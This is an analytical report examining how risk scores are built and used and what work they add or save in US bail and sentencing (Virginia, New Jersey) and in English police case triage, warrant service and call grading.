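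The racial gap did widen in the courts that responded most to the score, where Black defendants' sentences grew by about 17% relative to those of white defendants. The scores explain part of this, but judges were also more willing to excuse a high score when the defendant was white. Those judges may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so the result is a reason for concern but doesn't show what would happen if every court relied on the tool. The simulated increase for Black defendants shrinks and loses statistical significance if the simulation assumes that low-risk defendants facing prison get a short jail term instead of no time at all.

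### The sex-offender score that shortened sentences

Since July 2001 Virginia has used a separate tool for people convicted of rape or sexual assault. The commission built it from the records of 579 offenders to predict an arrest for another sex offence or other crime against a person within five years of release. The tool can only make the guideline recommendation more severe. A high score raises the upper end of the guideline range by 50%, 100% or 300%, depending on which of three thresholds it passes.

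Defendants just above the first threshold got sentences about 34% longer than those just below. But across everyone convicted of rape, the share sent to jail or prison fell by 5 percentage points after Virginia introduced the tool, and sentences were about 24% shorter, because judges cut the sentences of low scorers by more than they raised those of high scorers.

The tool ranked defendants against each other and gave no probability of reoffending, so judges could hardly have learned from it that sex offenders were safer than they had thought. Stevenson and Doleac think the tool gave judges political cover. Several judges told them that a low score works as a second opinion if a lenient sentence later attracts criticism. Albright's explanation for Kentucky is similar, though in Virginia the cover undid what the legislature wanted. Neither study observed judges' motives directly. Stevenson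 and Doleac did not estimate the effect on reoffending because most of the sex offenders stayed in prison throughout the follow-up period.

Judges still make little use of the extended sentencing range. According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, 61 people sentenced for rape and related offences in the 2025 financial year had scores high enough to extend the range. None received a sentence in the extended part, but six received sentences above the new upper limit.

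### How staff produce a bail score

The sentencing scores fitted into worksheets that officials already had to complete, but a bail score needs a separate operation. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) draws on 74 interviews, 48 of them in Virginia, and on visits to eight jurisdictions, where Riley shadowed pretrial officers, attended bail hearings and went into two jails. Virginia's 35 pretrial agencies have used the same instrument for more than two decades, but local staff apply it in different ways.

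A pretrial risk score starts with an interview in jail, and the pretrial agency depends on guards it does not employ to find the defendant and bring them to a secure room. Pretrial officers in one jurisdiction suspected that guards were reporting refusals that had never happened, to avoid the trouble. Other guards asked defendants whether they wanted to talk to the agency without explaining what the agency was or why the interview might help them. One manager raised the problem with the sheriff but concluded that little could be done, because supervisors worked too far from the jail to watch the guards. Pretrial officers can also decide that someone is too drunk or hostile to interview.

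When the interview does take place, the officer combines the answers with criminal records from a state database and assigns points. Some items require judgement. One officer counted defendants as employed if they worked 20 hours a week, whether or not they paid tax on the income, while a colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. The manual's examples of a history of drug abuse include treatment "in the past", with no limit on how long ago. Some officers relied on convictions, treatment and drug tests, while another relied on her conversations with defendants. She had learned to ask follow-up questions because defendants who said they had gone "a while" without drugs could mean three days or three years.

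The points give a risk level from 1 to 6, and a grid combines that level with the type of charge to produce a recommendation for release or detention. Officers can influence the result before anyone else sees it. One told Riley that when a defendant was borderline, he would change the answers about work and drugs to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes kept the new answers if he thought them legitimate. He said changing the answers usually made no difference.

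Officers can also override the recommendation openly, with a written reason. The state wants them to do this in no more than 15% of cases, but some get round the limit by leaving the recommendation unchanged and adding comments for the judge. Some officers recommended jail for homeless heroin users because they feared those people would die outside, although the tool predicts missed court dates and arrests, not overdoses. Others worried about blame, because a recommendation that protects a judge from criticism can expose the officer who signs it. One officer always opposed bail in rape cases so that the agency would not be responsible if the person offended again, saying "let the judge override me". One agency now prints a disclaimer on its reports saying that the recommendation is automatic and is not the opinion of its staff.

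The report then goes to the judge, the prosecutor and the defence. If the interview failed, the report has no score, and judges may take this as a sign that the defendant was uncooperative. A public defender told Riley that a note that the defendant would not cooperate "is used against the client", although refusing an interview does not indicate whether someone will come to court. A defendant may therefore be denied release because a guard chose not to walk to the cells.

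Riley's interviews reveal practices that court data would miss, but they don't show how common these practices are or how many outcomes they change. Some officers never overrode the tool. Not all of the discretion is harmful, since an officer may notice something unusual that the points leave out.

### How judges use the score in court

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts elsewhere in the country and watched 50 hours of bail hearings in one of them. A hearing typically lasted about five minutes. In three of the courts, many defendants had no lawyer. Judges often received the file as the clerk called the case, and one said that when he had no time to read a file, he went straight to the score. Another paid attention only to very high or very low scores because she learned nothing from those in the middle.

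The clearest time saving that judges described comes from reading less. The judge loses little if the score is right, but if an officer entered the wrong employment status in jail, the judge has skipped the pages that might have revealed the error. Automation bias can then be mistaken for efficiency.

Judges set scores aside when they disagreed with which factors the tool counted. One judge rejected a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score came from a long criminal record. Esthappan later watched the same judge interrupt a public defender who was citing a client's low score. The tool did not count weapons, and the judge ordered detention because the case involved a high-capacity gun magazine.

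Esthappan concludes that judges cite scores selectively and that this mostly helps them justify punitive decisions. The interviews clearly support the first claim, but the second is less certain because one judge described citing a score to justify releasing someone the victim wanted locked up. The sex-offender tool seems to have protected lenient judges in Virginia in a similar way. Esthappan acknowledges that the study did not measure how the scores affected release.

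### The missing hours

Stevenson and Doleac measured sentences and reoffending, while Riley and Esthappan recorded how people work. Their evidence supports the claims that a score takes labour to produce and that discretion weakens its effect. It cannot show whether Virginia's courts ended up with more work or less, because none of them measured total staff hours. The sentencing tool added a worksheet and removed no steps from a case. It also relies on the commission's support for the sentencing guidelines as a whole, which included 50 training seminars in the 2025 financial year and answers to 25 to 40 questions on a typical day.

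For bail, the closest thing to a measure of the staff work is a budget. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Report on Pretrial Services Agencies* (2025) counts 42,270 investigations in the same year and a total budget of $28.0 million, of which 92% went on staff. The same staff also supervised an average of 11,520 people a day, and the accounts do not separate the costs of the two jobs. Each investigation would cost about $150 if investigations took up a quarter of staff costs, and about $610 if they took up all of them.

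The state is now replacing the interview-based score with the Public Safety Assessment, the tool that Kentucky adopted, which needs only records. Three agencies had switched by April 2024, and the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services expects the rest to follow by the end of 2028. All three now score nearly everyone eligible, which they did not do before, so fewer defendants there should reach court without a score. The new tool also doesn't recommend release or detention, and it suggests conditions only after a judge has decided to release someone.

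Dropping the interview from the score should save time on each case, but the agencies will score more people. State law still requires pretrial officers to interview defendants, so many jail visits may continue. Relying on records also leads to disputes. A manager in another state that uses the Public Safety Assessment told Riley that counties there entered the same data in different ways, and someone still has to decide which local crimes count as violent.

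## New Jersey: fewer people held on bail, more people for the courts to supervise

New Jersey has used the Public Safety Assessment, the records-based score that Virginia is now adopting, statewide since 1 January 2017. The same day, the state almost entirely stopped using money bail, judges gained the power to hold dangerous defendants without bail, and a new Pretrial Services Program began supervising defendants released before trial. Hardly anyone now waits in jail because they cannot pay a small sum. But the courts have about 46,000 defendants to monitor and have asked for 50% more money to do it.

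### From arrest to monitoring

A police officer first decides whether to charge someone by summons or ask a judicial officer for a warrant. People given a summons go home at once with a court date. A warrant usually means a day or two in jail while the courts decide about release. Before choosing, officers are supposed to take fingerprints, which lets them run a preliminary version of the risk score. According to the New Jersey Judiciary's *Initial Release Decisions for Criminal Justice Reform Eligible Defendants*, police charged 83,183 defendants in 2024, of whom 46,005 received a summons and 37,178 a warrant.

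Court staff then produce the full assessment for everyone with a warrant. The New Jersey Judiciary's annual report on the reform for 2022 to 2024 lists nine factors: the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was already pending, earlier convictions for minor, serious and violent offences (three factors), missed court dates in the past two years and before that (two factors), and any earlier sentence to jail or prison. A weighted formula turns these into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new offence, and adds a flag if the risk of a new violent offence looks high.

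The Decision-Making Framework, a set of rules, combines the scores with the current charge to produce a recommendation. It also compensates for gaps in the score, which gives one pending charge the same weight as five. Since 2017 the framework has recommended against release for anyone who already has two open cases from earlier arrests, and a 2022 law requires the same recommendation for many gun charges. The recommendation is advisory. A judge can detain someone only if the prosecutor files a motion and the judge finds that no set of conditions would reasonably protect the public, bring the defendant to court and prevent interference with the case. Everyone else is released at one of five release levels.

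| Level | What the defendant must do | Contacts a year | People released in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release on recognizance | No reporting | 0 | 2,871 |
| 1 | Telephone once a month | 12 | 8,071 |
| 2 | Telephone once and visit once a month | 24 | 5,302 |
| 3 | Telephone and visit every other week | 52 | 10,694 |
| 3+ | As level 3, with home detention and sometimes an electronic tag | 52 | 1,320 |

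### What fell

On one day in October 2012, 1,547 people, 12% of those in New Jersey's county jails, were there because they had not paid bail of $2,500 or less. That finding helped persuade the state to change the law. The New Jersey Judiciary has repeated the count each October since 2018, and in the five years to 2024 it found fewer than 100 such people every time. Judges now seldom set money bail, so the count would have fallen sharply even if they had ordered the same people held without bail. But the jails also held fewer people overall, which suggests that many of them were released.

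The New Jersey Judiciary's figures for the first half of 2025 show 6,661 people in jail awaiting trial, 27.9% fewer than at the end of 2015. About three-quarters of that drop came before the law took effect on 1 January 2017, and the number has fallen only 9.1% since then. Judges and prosecutors may have started to change their habits before the law required it. If so, the reform deserves some credit for the earlier drop, but the counts cannot show how much.

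New Jersey's pretrial jail population fell 30% before the pandemic, from 7,326 at the start of 2017 to 5,163 at the end of 2019. It fell further, to 4,217 in April 2020, then rose as courts suspended jury trials and detained people waited longer.

The reform has not reduced the racial imbalance in the jails. Black residents make up 15% of the state's population, but they were about 54% of people in jail in 2012, 60% in 2021 and 56% in October 2024.

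### A new kind of hearing

The reform gave courts the power to hold someone without the option of bail and introduced the hearing at which lawyers argue about it. The figures below come from the New Jersey Judiciary's 2023 *Report of the Reconvened Joint Committee on Criminal Justice* and from the courts' later statistics. A panel of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and others wrote the report.

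| Year | Motions filed | Withdrawn or dismissed | Denied | Granted | Granted, as share of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 17,981 | 4,540 | 5,467 | 7,974 | 59% |
| 2018 | 21,422 | 4,613 | 8,012 | 8,797 | 52% |
| 2019 | 19,487 | 4,454 | 7,577 | 7,456 | 50% |
| 2020 | 15,267 | 2,616 | 6,047 | 6,604 | 52% |
| 2021 | 15,439 | 2,613 | 6,009 | 6,817 | 53% |
| 2022 | 14,973 | 2,672 | 5,335 | 6,966 | 57% |
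| 2023 | 15,722 | 3,028 | 5,046 | 7,648 | 60% |
| 2024 | 15,925 | 3,317 | 4,776 | 7,832 | 62% |
| January to June 2025 | 7,909 | 1,609 | 2,420 | 3,880 | 62% |

Judges therefore decide more than 12,000 of these motions a year, and each takes the time of a prosecutor, a defence lawyer and a judge. The reform also ended most arguments over bail amounts. The courts publish the number of motions but not the hours spent on them, so it is unclear whether judges now spend more time on pretrial detention than before.

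The defendant usually waits in jail for five to seven days before the hearing. In 2024, prosecutors withdrew or judges denied just over half of the detention motions. If the defendants in the 4,776 motions that judges denied waited five days each, they spent almost 24,000 days in jail in total before a judge allowed their release.

The courts' best-known measure of speed leaves out these delays. The New Jersey Judiciary reports that judges made more than 97% of initial release decisions within 48 hours, and three-quarters within 24. Those figures exclude everyone who faced a detention motion, which was 43% of people charged by warrant in 2024.

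Practice also varies between counties, even though they use the same score. In 2024, prosecutors sought detention for 78% of people charged by warrant in Atlantic County, compared with 26% in Hunterdon County. Judges granted 39% of the motions they decided in Ocean County and 74% in Morris County. The 2023 committee doubted that local differences in crime explained all of the variation between counties, and it recommended more training.

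### 115 defendants for each worker

Supervision is the largest new task. The New Jersey Judiciary, answering the legislature's questions about the 2026–27 budget, reported 45,794 defendants on monitoring in January 2025, up from 18,741 in 2018. It had filled 398 posts in the Pretrial Services Program, or one for every 115 defendants, compared with one authorised post for every 94 in January 2020. The courts would need about 90 more staff to return to that ratio.

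If everyone on monitoring has the same mix of levels as the people judges released in 2024 with a duty to report, the average defendant must make about 33 contacts a year. A worker with 115 defendants must then handle about 3,800 contacts a year, or 17 every working day. The same staff also produced 54,633 risk assessments in 2024, about 137 per worker.

Electronic tags add work at night and on weekends. Staff receive an alert when someone enters a forbidden area or tampers with the device, but they cannot send an officer themselves. The New Jersey Judiciary's 2023 committee found that in all but two counties, staff had to call the police non-emergency number and ask for an officer to check the defendant's home. The officer reported back, and if the defendant was somewhere forbidden, staff had to find a judge to issue a warrant. The committee considered this inefficient and dangerous for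 victims, and thought it helped explain why judges rarely used the tags.

Some of this supervision replaces work in the county jails, because some defendants who would once have been held there now report to court staff, whom the state pays. But the jails held only 9,235 people awaiting trial at the end of 2015, and the courts now monitor five times that number. Slower cases would have increased the jail population under the old law too. Still, most of the people on monitoring would probably have paid bail or gone home on a promise to return, so supervising them is new work for court employees, who would not have had to telephone them every month.

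The pretrial programme's funding has stayed at $24.2 million a year since July 2019, when the state stopped relying on court filing fees to pay for it. The courts have asked for another $12.4 million, of which 94% would go on salaries. None of it would pay for drug treatment, housing or transport for defendants. In 2023 the state programme had about $480 for each person it monitored, while the federal courts' programme in New Jersey had about $4,300. The Office of Legislative Services' *FY 2027 Appropriations Act* (2026) puts the Judiciary's total at $961.1 million, the amount the governor had proposed, but that total does not show how much of the requested money the pretrial programme received.

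### Why so many people are on monitoring

The courts attribute the growth mainly to slow cases. They suspended jury trials for most of 2020, and judges left faster than the state replaced them. Vacancies rose from 25 when the reform began to a peak of 78 in May 2022 (Grant, 2024, *Acting Administrative Director Glenn A. Grant Remarks before Senate Budget and Appropriations*). The share of cases that had ended by 31 October of the year after they began fell from 78% for cases begun in 2017 to 47% for those begun in 2023.

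The effect of delay is easy to estimate, because

people on monitoring ≈ people placed on it each year × average years each person stays

From 2017 to 2019, judges placed about 29,500 people a year on levels that required reporting. From 2020 to 2022 they placed about 23,700 a year, 20% fewer. Yet the number on monitoring rose by 58% between January 2020 and February 2023. The average stay must therefore have grown, by a rough estimate from about one year to nearly two. The estimate assumes a steady flow of people, and the 2023 committee put the increase in the average pretrial period at only a little over 100 days. But the courts' statistics cover each case only until October of the next year, so they probably miss much of the longest waits.

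Police use of warrants cannot explain why the number of people on monitoring went up. Only people charged by warrant can be put on monitoring, and the number of warrants fell from about 40,000 in 2017 to 33,000 in 2022. Warrants rose from 29% to 45% of charges over the same years because police issued far fewer summonses. The number of warrants has since recovered to more than 38,000, which may help explain why the number on monitoring has not come down.

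The pandemic cannot account for all of the growth either. Courts took the 2020 count on 22 January, before the pandemic reached New Jersey, and the number had already risen by 56% in two years. The programme was a year old in 2018 and was probably still growing to its normal size, so the 144% increase that legislators cite starts from an unusually low base. Monitoring has also grown fast elsewhere since the pandemic. In California, average caseloads rose from 22,000 to 33,000 in two years, according to CPOC's *Restore $20 Million Cut from California Pretrial Services*, a flyer chief probation officers used to lobby against a budget cut.

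If a shortage of judges is the main cause, the number should soon fall. Blee (2026) told legislators in *Remarks of Michael J. Blee, Acting Administrative Director of the Courts* that only 17 judicial posts were vacant by April 2026. That is fewer than when the reform began, though the new judges will need time to clear the old cases.

It is harder to tell how much the score contributed to the smaller jail population or the larger caseload. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that backed the Public Safety Assessment, describes the score as one part of a package that also included pretrial supervision, a speedy-trial law and detention without bail. The package took effect statewide on a single day, so a convincing estimate would have to use other states for comparison. The requirement to report to a court officer comes from the framework rather than the score itself. The framework applies it to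 higher scores and more serious charges, and the courts could set a lighter requirement.

### A rule that cuts contacts but not cases

In September 2024 the state's Supreme Court changed a rule so that defendants who follow their release conditions can move to a lower level of monitoring. The 2023 committee had proposed allowing this after at least six months of compliance, with both sides notified and given a chance to object. The number of people on monitoring did not fall afterwards, because the rule does not let anyone leave monitoring entirely.

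The rule can still save work. A defendant who moves from level 3 to level 2 is required to have 24 contacts a year instead of 52. This reduces the workload but not the number of defendants, so the ratio of 115 defendants per worker would not show any improvement. But someone has to check each defendant's record and notify the lawyers. The New Jersey Judiciary told legislators that it had no data showing any savings.

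A second plan, which the courts released in March 2024, aims to reduce the backlog to its pre-pandemic level within three years. It prioritizes detained defendants whose trial deadlines are close. That is sensible because they lose the most by waiting, but it does little to reduce the number of defendants waiting at home for trial.

The courts could save more work by assigning lower supervision levels at the start. If judges had put half of 2024's level 3 defendants on level 1, that year's releases would have required a quarter fewer contacts. The published figures don't show whether more of those defendants would then have missed court.

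### The courts' defence

Blee maintains that the reform "continues to operate as intended", and the courts have three kinds of evidence for this. The first is attendance. More than 90% of defendants arrested in each year from 2021 to 2023 came to court. The New Jersey Judiciary's 2023 committee claimed that attendance improved from 92.7% in 2014 to 97.1% in 2020, but many hearings moved to telephone and video in 2020. In the first three years of the reform, when defendants had to travel to court, the rate was between 89% and 91%. If the figures are comparable, attendance fell slightly after the state gave up money bail.

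The second concerns new charges. Among people arrested in 2023, about 1% were charged with one of the most serious violent crimes or a gun offence while on release. The rate for all indictable offences, New Jersey's term for more serious crimes, was much higher, at 17.6%. It had been just under 14% in the first three years and rose above 20% for people arrested from 2020 to 2022. The courts point out that longer cases give people more time to be rearrested, and that new laws have erased many low-risk cases from the data. Both would push the rate up even if nobody behaved any worse. The committee's claim that "nearly all" released defendants avoid a new charge is still wrong on its own figures. Among released defendants arrested in 2021, police rearrested 20% of those who had no other open case at the time and 57% of those with at least two earlier arrests still pending.

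The third is the accuracy of the score. The assessment clearly separates low risks from high ones. Over the same three years, fewer than 12% of released defendants with the lowest score for new offences faced a new charge, compared with more than 61% of those with the highest. The violence flag is much less reliable. About 17% of released defendants with the flag faced a new violent charge, compared with 8% of those without it, so more than four in five of these flags were false positives. The flag might look more accurate if the data could include detained defendants.

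Police often depart from the preliminary score. In 2021, 7,258 released defendants had two or more earlier arrests pending. The score would have recommended a warrant for all of them, but officers charged 67% by summons. The committee suspected that officers were not following their guidance. But in most of these summons cases, the new charge was too minor for detention, and a warrant would have put the defendant in jail for a night or two and given the courts another person to monitor.

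### What monitoring costs the defendant

People on monitoring have not been convicted of the charge, and many will report for a year or longer. At level 3 they must make 26 visits a year. If each visit takes two hours with travel, that is more than a working week. The courts have no budget to help with transport. Since the pandemic, staff have replaced some visits with video calls, which should make reporting easier for anyone with a phone and a private place to use it.

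Supervision can also lead back to jail. When someone breaks a condition and must see a judge, staff file a violation and schedule a hearing. Prosecutors can ask the judge to revoke release. They did so 2,044 times in 2022, and judges agreed in 863 cases. Some of these motions followed new arrests and others broken conditions. Since 2023, prosecutors have also been able to bring a new criminal case, for contempt, against people who break home detention or contact a victim against a court order.

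A monthly telephone call is a small burden for someone who would otherwise have spent months in jail. But for people who would have been released anyway, reporting is a new duty that needs to be justified by some benefit. The New Jersey Judiciary already sends automatic reminders of court dates by text, email or telephone. Its attendance figures combine people who report every other week with people on summonses, who do not have to report, so the figures cannot be used to tell whether reporting brings anyone to court who would not have come after a text message alone.

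## Police software that decides which crimes, warrants and calls get attention

Police can drop a case altogether, whereas a judge who uses a bail score still has the same number of defendants. Software that picks out crimes that are unlikely to be solved can therefore cut a force's caseload immediately. This harms victims whose cases officers could have solved. These victims are hard to count because nobody knows how a closed case would have ended.

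### Points for clues

Police scored crimes on paper long before they had machine learning. In the 1970s the Stanford Research Institute in California built points systems for burglary and robbery. Johnson and Healy (1978), in *Felony Investigation Decision Models*, applied both systems to cases in Minnesota. They describe a decision model as a set of weighted items of information that predict how a case will end when they appear in the crime report.

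The burglary version gave 9 points for a suspect's name or description, 7 for a witness's report and 7 for usable fingerprints, with smaller amounts for other details. Detectives followed up a case if it scored more than 10, so a description of the suspect qualified only with other evidence, such as usable fingerprints. The National Institute of Law Enforcement and Criminal Justice (1977), a research arm of the US Justice Department, reprinted parts of the Stanford report in a manual with a chapter on case screening.

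*Managing case assignments* (Eck, 1979) tested the burglary model on about 12,000 cases from 26 police departments, and the model correctly predicted the result in 85% of them. High accuracy is easy to reach when most burglaries go unsolved. If detectives solve one burglary in ten, a rule that predicts no case will be solved is right 90% of the time.

A points system also ranks cases by the chance of an arrest, which is slightly different from what a manager needs to know. Eck (1992), in *Criminal Investigation*, proposed that detectives in effect sort cases into three groups: those that no reasonable effort will solve, those that the first officers at the scene have practically solved, and those that depend on further work. The practically solved cases get the most points, although a detective's time may make more difference to a case ranked in the middle.

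### Kent's eight questions

Kent Police, a large county force in south-east England, revived the idea in January 2018 with its Evidence-Based Investigative Tool (EBIT) for minor assaults and public order offences. McFadzien, Pughsley and colleagues (2020) explain how it works in *The Evidence-Based Investigative Tool (EBIT)*. The paper is the force's account of its own tool, since three of the four authors served in Kent Police, one as its chief constable.

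After a preliminary investigation, control-room staff answer eight yes-or-no questions about the evidence. Each "yes" adds a weight from a statistical model:

log-odds = −6.76 + 3.46 (named suspect) + 2.39 (victim supports prosecution) + 1.90 (forensic evidence) + 1.61 (reported within 28 days) + 1.41 (police evidence) + 0.68 (CCTV) + 0.63 (linked to other cases) + 0.38 (cooperative witness)

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−log-odds))

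A recent case with a named suspect and a supportive victim scores 0.67. If nobody can name a suspect, the score drops to 0.06. Cases at 0.5 or above go straight to an investigator.

Read as a probability, the score overstates the chance of solving a case. The developers fitted the model to a sample of 482 solved and 522 unsolved cases, but police had solved only about 12% of the cases it was drawn from. Corrected for this, a score of 0.5 means roughly a one-in-eight chance. A case counts as solved if it ended in a charge, a caution or another formal penalty.

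The tool has several safeguards. It excludes domestic abuse, hate crime and more serious assaults. Staff see only the advice, not the score. When the score is low, they must answer questions about the public interest, such as whether the victim has suffered repeatedly, whether the suspect held a position of trust and whether the suspect is on bail. Some answers send the case to a supervisor, who can assign it anyway. The developers also left out two weak predictors, the victim's drinking and who reported the crime, because they thought the public would find it unfair to treat a drunk victim differently from a sober one.

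Kent has tested the tool on three sets of cases.

| | Old cases from 2016 | Live use, first half of 2018 | Randomised check, published 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 931 | 7,947 | 788 |
| Recommended for investigation | 289 (31%) | 3,427 (43%) | 360 (46%) |
| Solved, among those recommended | 113 (39%) | 175 (5%) | 19 (5%) |
| Solved, among the rest | 26 of 642 (4%) | a small number | 3 of 428 (0.7%) |

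In the 2016 test, the tool would have missed 26 of the 139 cases that police solved, or 19%. The study's summary gives a lower figure for false negatives, 3%, because it divides the 26 missed cases by all 931 cases, most of which nobody solved. The tool was correct for 78% of the cases. A rule that closed every case would have been correct for 85% but solved none, so accuracy is a poor way to judge such a tool. Precision, the share of cases selected for investigation that police solved, is more informative. It was 39% for the tool and would be 15% if police investigated every case.

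In live use, precision fell to 5%. McFadzien and colleagues do not explain the drop, but they show that recorded offences of this kind had doubled nationally in five years, mainly because of new recording rules, while the number that police solved hardly changed. That trend would lower precision, but probably not this far in two years. Officers may have been resolving the easiest cases before anyone opened the tool, or putting less effort into the cases they were given. Even so, cases ranked in the top quarter of those recommended were 2.7 times as likely to be solved as those in the bottom quarter.

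### Did Kent save time?

The tool led police to investigate fewer cases, and it added a desk review of every case and a supervisor's review of some. McFadzien and colleagues asked how much wasted effort the tool prevented, but they measured this in cases and did not record hours.

The time saved can be roughly estimated. The study's false-positive rate of 73% before the tool suggests that police used to assign nearly three-quarters of the cases they failed to solve. If they also assigned every case they solved, about 77% of all cases went to an investigator. A fall to 43% would mean about 2,700 fewer investigations in six months. If each desk review took 15 minutes, staff spent about 2,000 hours on them, and the force saved time overall as long as the average investigation took more than 45 minutes. It very likely did, since these cases often need an arrest and interviews. The case that screening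 saved work is therefore stronger for Kent than for any of the courts in the earlier sections, though supervisors' time and complaints from victims would reduce the saving.

Some victims may also have called again. In Gloucestershire, postponing minor incidents created a lot of rework, and closing a case could do the same. The 2020 study did not measure repeat calls or victims' opinions.

### Cases that nobody investigates

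Kent's 2016 records came from a period when officers already chose which cases to pursue, so a case they dropped appears as unsolved even if a week's work would have solved it. Using a solvability model adds a feedback loop, because the force closes low-scoring cases and records them as unsolved. Anyone who refits the model to those records will find that low scores predict failure very well. Bail researchers have the same problem with jailed defendants, because they can't observe what those people would have done if released.

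The remedy is to investigate some of the cases that the tool would close. McFadzien and Sherman (2021), in *Hold them or fold them*, report that Kent Police sent 788 randomly selected cases for full investigation, whatever the tool advised. Police solved 22 of them. The tool had recommended investigating 19 of those and would have closed the other three.

This is the best evidence for the tool. Investigators had to work through about 143 low-scoring cases to solve one, compared with 19 recommended cases. If the rate of one in 143 also held for the 4,520 cases the tool did not recommend in the first half of 2018, investigating them all would have solved about 32 more. But the tool missed too few cases for much confidence in its miss rate. It missed three out of 22, or 14%, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 35%. McFadzien and Sherman recommend repeating the check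 continuously, which takes up some of the time the tool saves.

Other English forces have tried solvability scores for burglary. *Solving burglary offences* describes a model built on half of the 9,655 burglaries reported to one force in three years and tested on the other half. In a simulation, it would have cut the investigative workload by up to 42.2%, or 1,321 cases a year, compared with investigating every burglary in full, which few forces do. The estimate counts cases rather than hours.

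Victims may find it hard to learn how such a tool has treated them. ICO's *Norfolk Constabulary* (2019), a ruling by Britain's information regulator, concerned a request for information about the force's burglary algorithm. The force disclosed how many cases the algorithm had analysed but refused the rest of the request because answering it would cost too much. The regulator accepted the refusal but found that the force had breached a separate duty under freedom of information law.

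### When every lead counts

Policy in England and Wales then moved the other way. HMICFRS (2022), the police inspectorate, examined burglary, robbery and theft, and its chief inspector called the low charge rates "unacceptable and unsustainable". In August 2023 the government announced that all forces had agreed to follow all reasonable lines of enquiry, however minor the crime.

A solvability score and this policy can lead to different decisions about the same case. Suppose a stranger punches someone outside a shop, the victim reports it that day and wants a prosecution, and a camera recorded the attack. Nobody knows the attacker's name. Kent's formula gives this case 0.11, far below the threshold. Yet looking for the attacker on the recording is an obvious line of enquiry, and it might produce a named suspect, which would greatly raise the score. McFadzien and colleagues found that most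 of the low-scoring cases that police later solved were ones they had reopened after receiving new evidence, often CCTV footage or a suspect's name.

The word "reasonable" leaves room for some triage. A force can decide that a case with no witness, camera or suspect has no line to follow, and the tool would also close most of those cases. But the policy makes it hard to defend closing a case that has a lead on the grounds that such leads seldom succeed. Inspectors have also continued to ask for faster sorting. In a formal response to one of their reports, the Suffolk Police and Crime Commissioner (2025) quotes a recommendation that, by the end of 2025, chief constables minimise delays in assessing and allocating crimes.

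It is unclear whether Kent still uses its tool. The Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *Research and Consultancy* page lists crime triage algorithms the company built for Kent, Dyfed-Powys, West Yorkshire, and Avon and Somerset, but does not date them. HMICFRS's *Kent PEEL 2018*, an inspection from the tool's first year, found that decisions about allocating crimes were reasonably consistent across the force but did not test whether the tool was the reason.

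Forces also abandon such tools because of the upkeep. Durham's police used a model called HART to predict whether people they had arrested would reoffend. According to Police Professional's *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, the force stopped using it in September 2020 because of the resources needed to keep refreshing the model and to meet legal and ethical requirements.

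### A warrant list with half the names missing

Police can also use scores to choose among people they already have the power to arrest. American courts issue far more arrest warrants than police can serve, many of them for missed court dates. On one day in 2011, a national database held 1.95 million active warrants, about 60% of them for breaches of bail, probation or other court orders.

In *A field-experiment testing the impact of a warrant service prioritization strategy*, Taniguchi, Aagaard and colleagues (2023) tested whether a ranked list would help, working with the police in Greensboro, North Carolina, from March to July 2019. A machine-learning model fitted to 341,950 older warrants predicted which people would be arrested for a violent crime while they had an outstanding warrant. Patrol officers could see the results as a map and a list on their in-car computers.

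The researchers randomly hid half of the people on the list from officers. Officers could still arrest someone in the hidden half, for example after a traffic stop, but the software did not prompt them to look for that person. Any difference between the two halves would show the list's effect.

| | Visible to officers | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| People served with a warrant | 202 | 215 |
| Median days to service, if served | 18 | 17 |

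None of the differences was statistically significant, and the people officers served from the visible half were not higher-risk than those they served from the other half. The trial could have detected a change of 11 or 12 percentage points in the share of warrants served, so it may have missed a smaller benefit. The paper's total of 488 people served does not match the sum of the two groups.

Police served warrants about 33% faster during the experiment than before it. But they served the hidden warrants as fast as the visible ones, so the ranking cannot explain the improvement. Emails from senior officers urging patrols to serve warrants may have helped.

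The list failed mainly because officers hardly used it. Patrol officers told the researchers they had no time for warrants and that commanders cared more about other work. The force had disbanded its dedicated warrant squad two years earlier to save money. Serving a warrant usually took two officers, and only 19% of the attempts they logged succeeded. Of 81 notes officers filed, 39 concerned bad addresses and 36 people who did not answer or could not be found. Better address data might have fixed some of this, but a better risk score would not have helped.

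The experiment may have made the tool less effective, because some officers noticed that people they knew to be wanted were missing from the list and began to doubt the whole system. Taniguchi and colleagues conclude that the result probably reflects a failure of implementation. That is fair, but officers at an agency that buys such a list will be just as busy.

The software did not replace any existing task, because officers had not been working through the warrants in order. It added work for a staff member, who had to look up each person's criminal record in another database and type it in by hand. Nobody measured how long that took, but the researchers call it resource-intensive and give it as one reason the trial was short. The software made no measurable difference to whom Greensboro's officers arrested.

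### Language models in the control room

English police control rooms grade calls with a framework called THRIVE, which stands for threat, harm, risk, investigation, vulnerability and engagement (College of Policing, *Improving call management*, 2023). Call handlers weigh these while they talk to the caller, search police records and type notes. Software companies now offer language models to do much of the searching, typing and grading.

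Humberside Police tried one such product, from the British company Untrite, on domestic abuse calls in 2023. According to UKAuthority's *Humberside Police tests AI for domestic abuse calls*, the software transcribed the call, ran background searches and checked, for instance, whether a suspect had a warning marker for violence or firearms. The force and its partners called the trial successful but gave no figures. Karanasios (2026), in *Will AI tools make better police officers?*, reports that by March 2026 English forces were using Untrite Thrive day to day to help control-room staff allocate resources.

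In Policing TV's *AI in control rooms*, Untrite's founder explains how the company is helping forces cut call-handling times. According to *Intelligent response*, a Police Professional feature that promotes such software, the software completes a THRIVE assessment in about three seconds, and the operator then needs "a minute or two" to check and correct it. The time saved therefore depends mainly on how long the check takes. If a handler used to grade a call in two minutes, a two-minute check saves nothing, while a ten-second check would save time but risk automation bias.

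Humberside has since paid for an outside evaluation. Find Tender's *Comprehensive evaluation conducted by the University of Sussex* (2025) records a contract worth £13,662, running from 12 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. Eleven weeks may be enough to measure how long calls take, but it is hardly enough to learn whether callers graded as low risk later came to harm.

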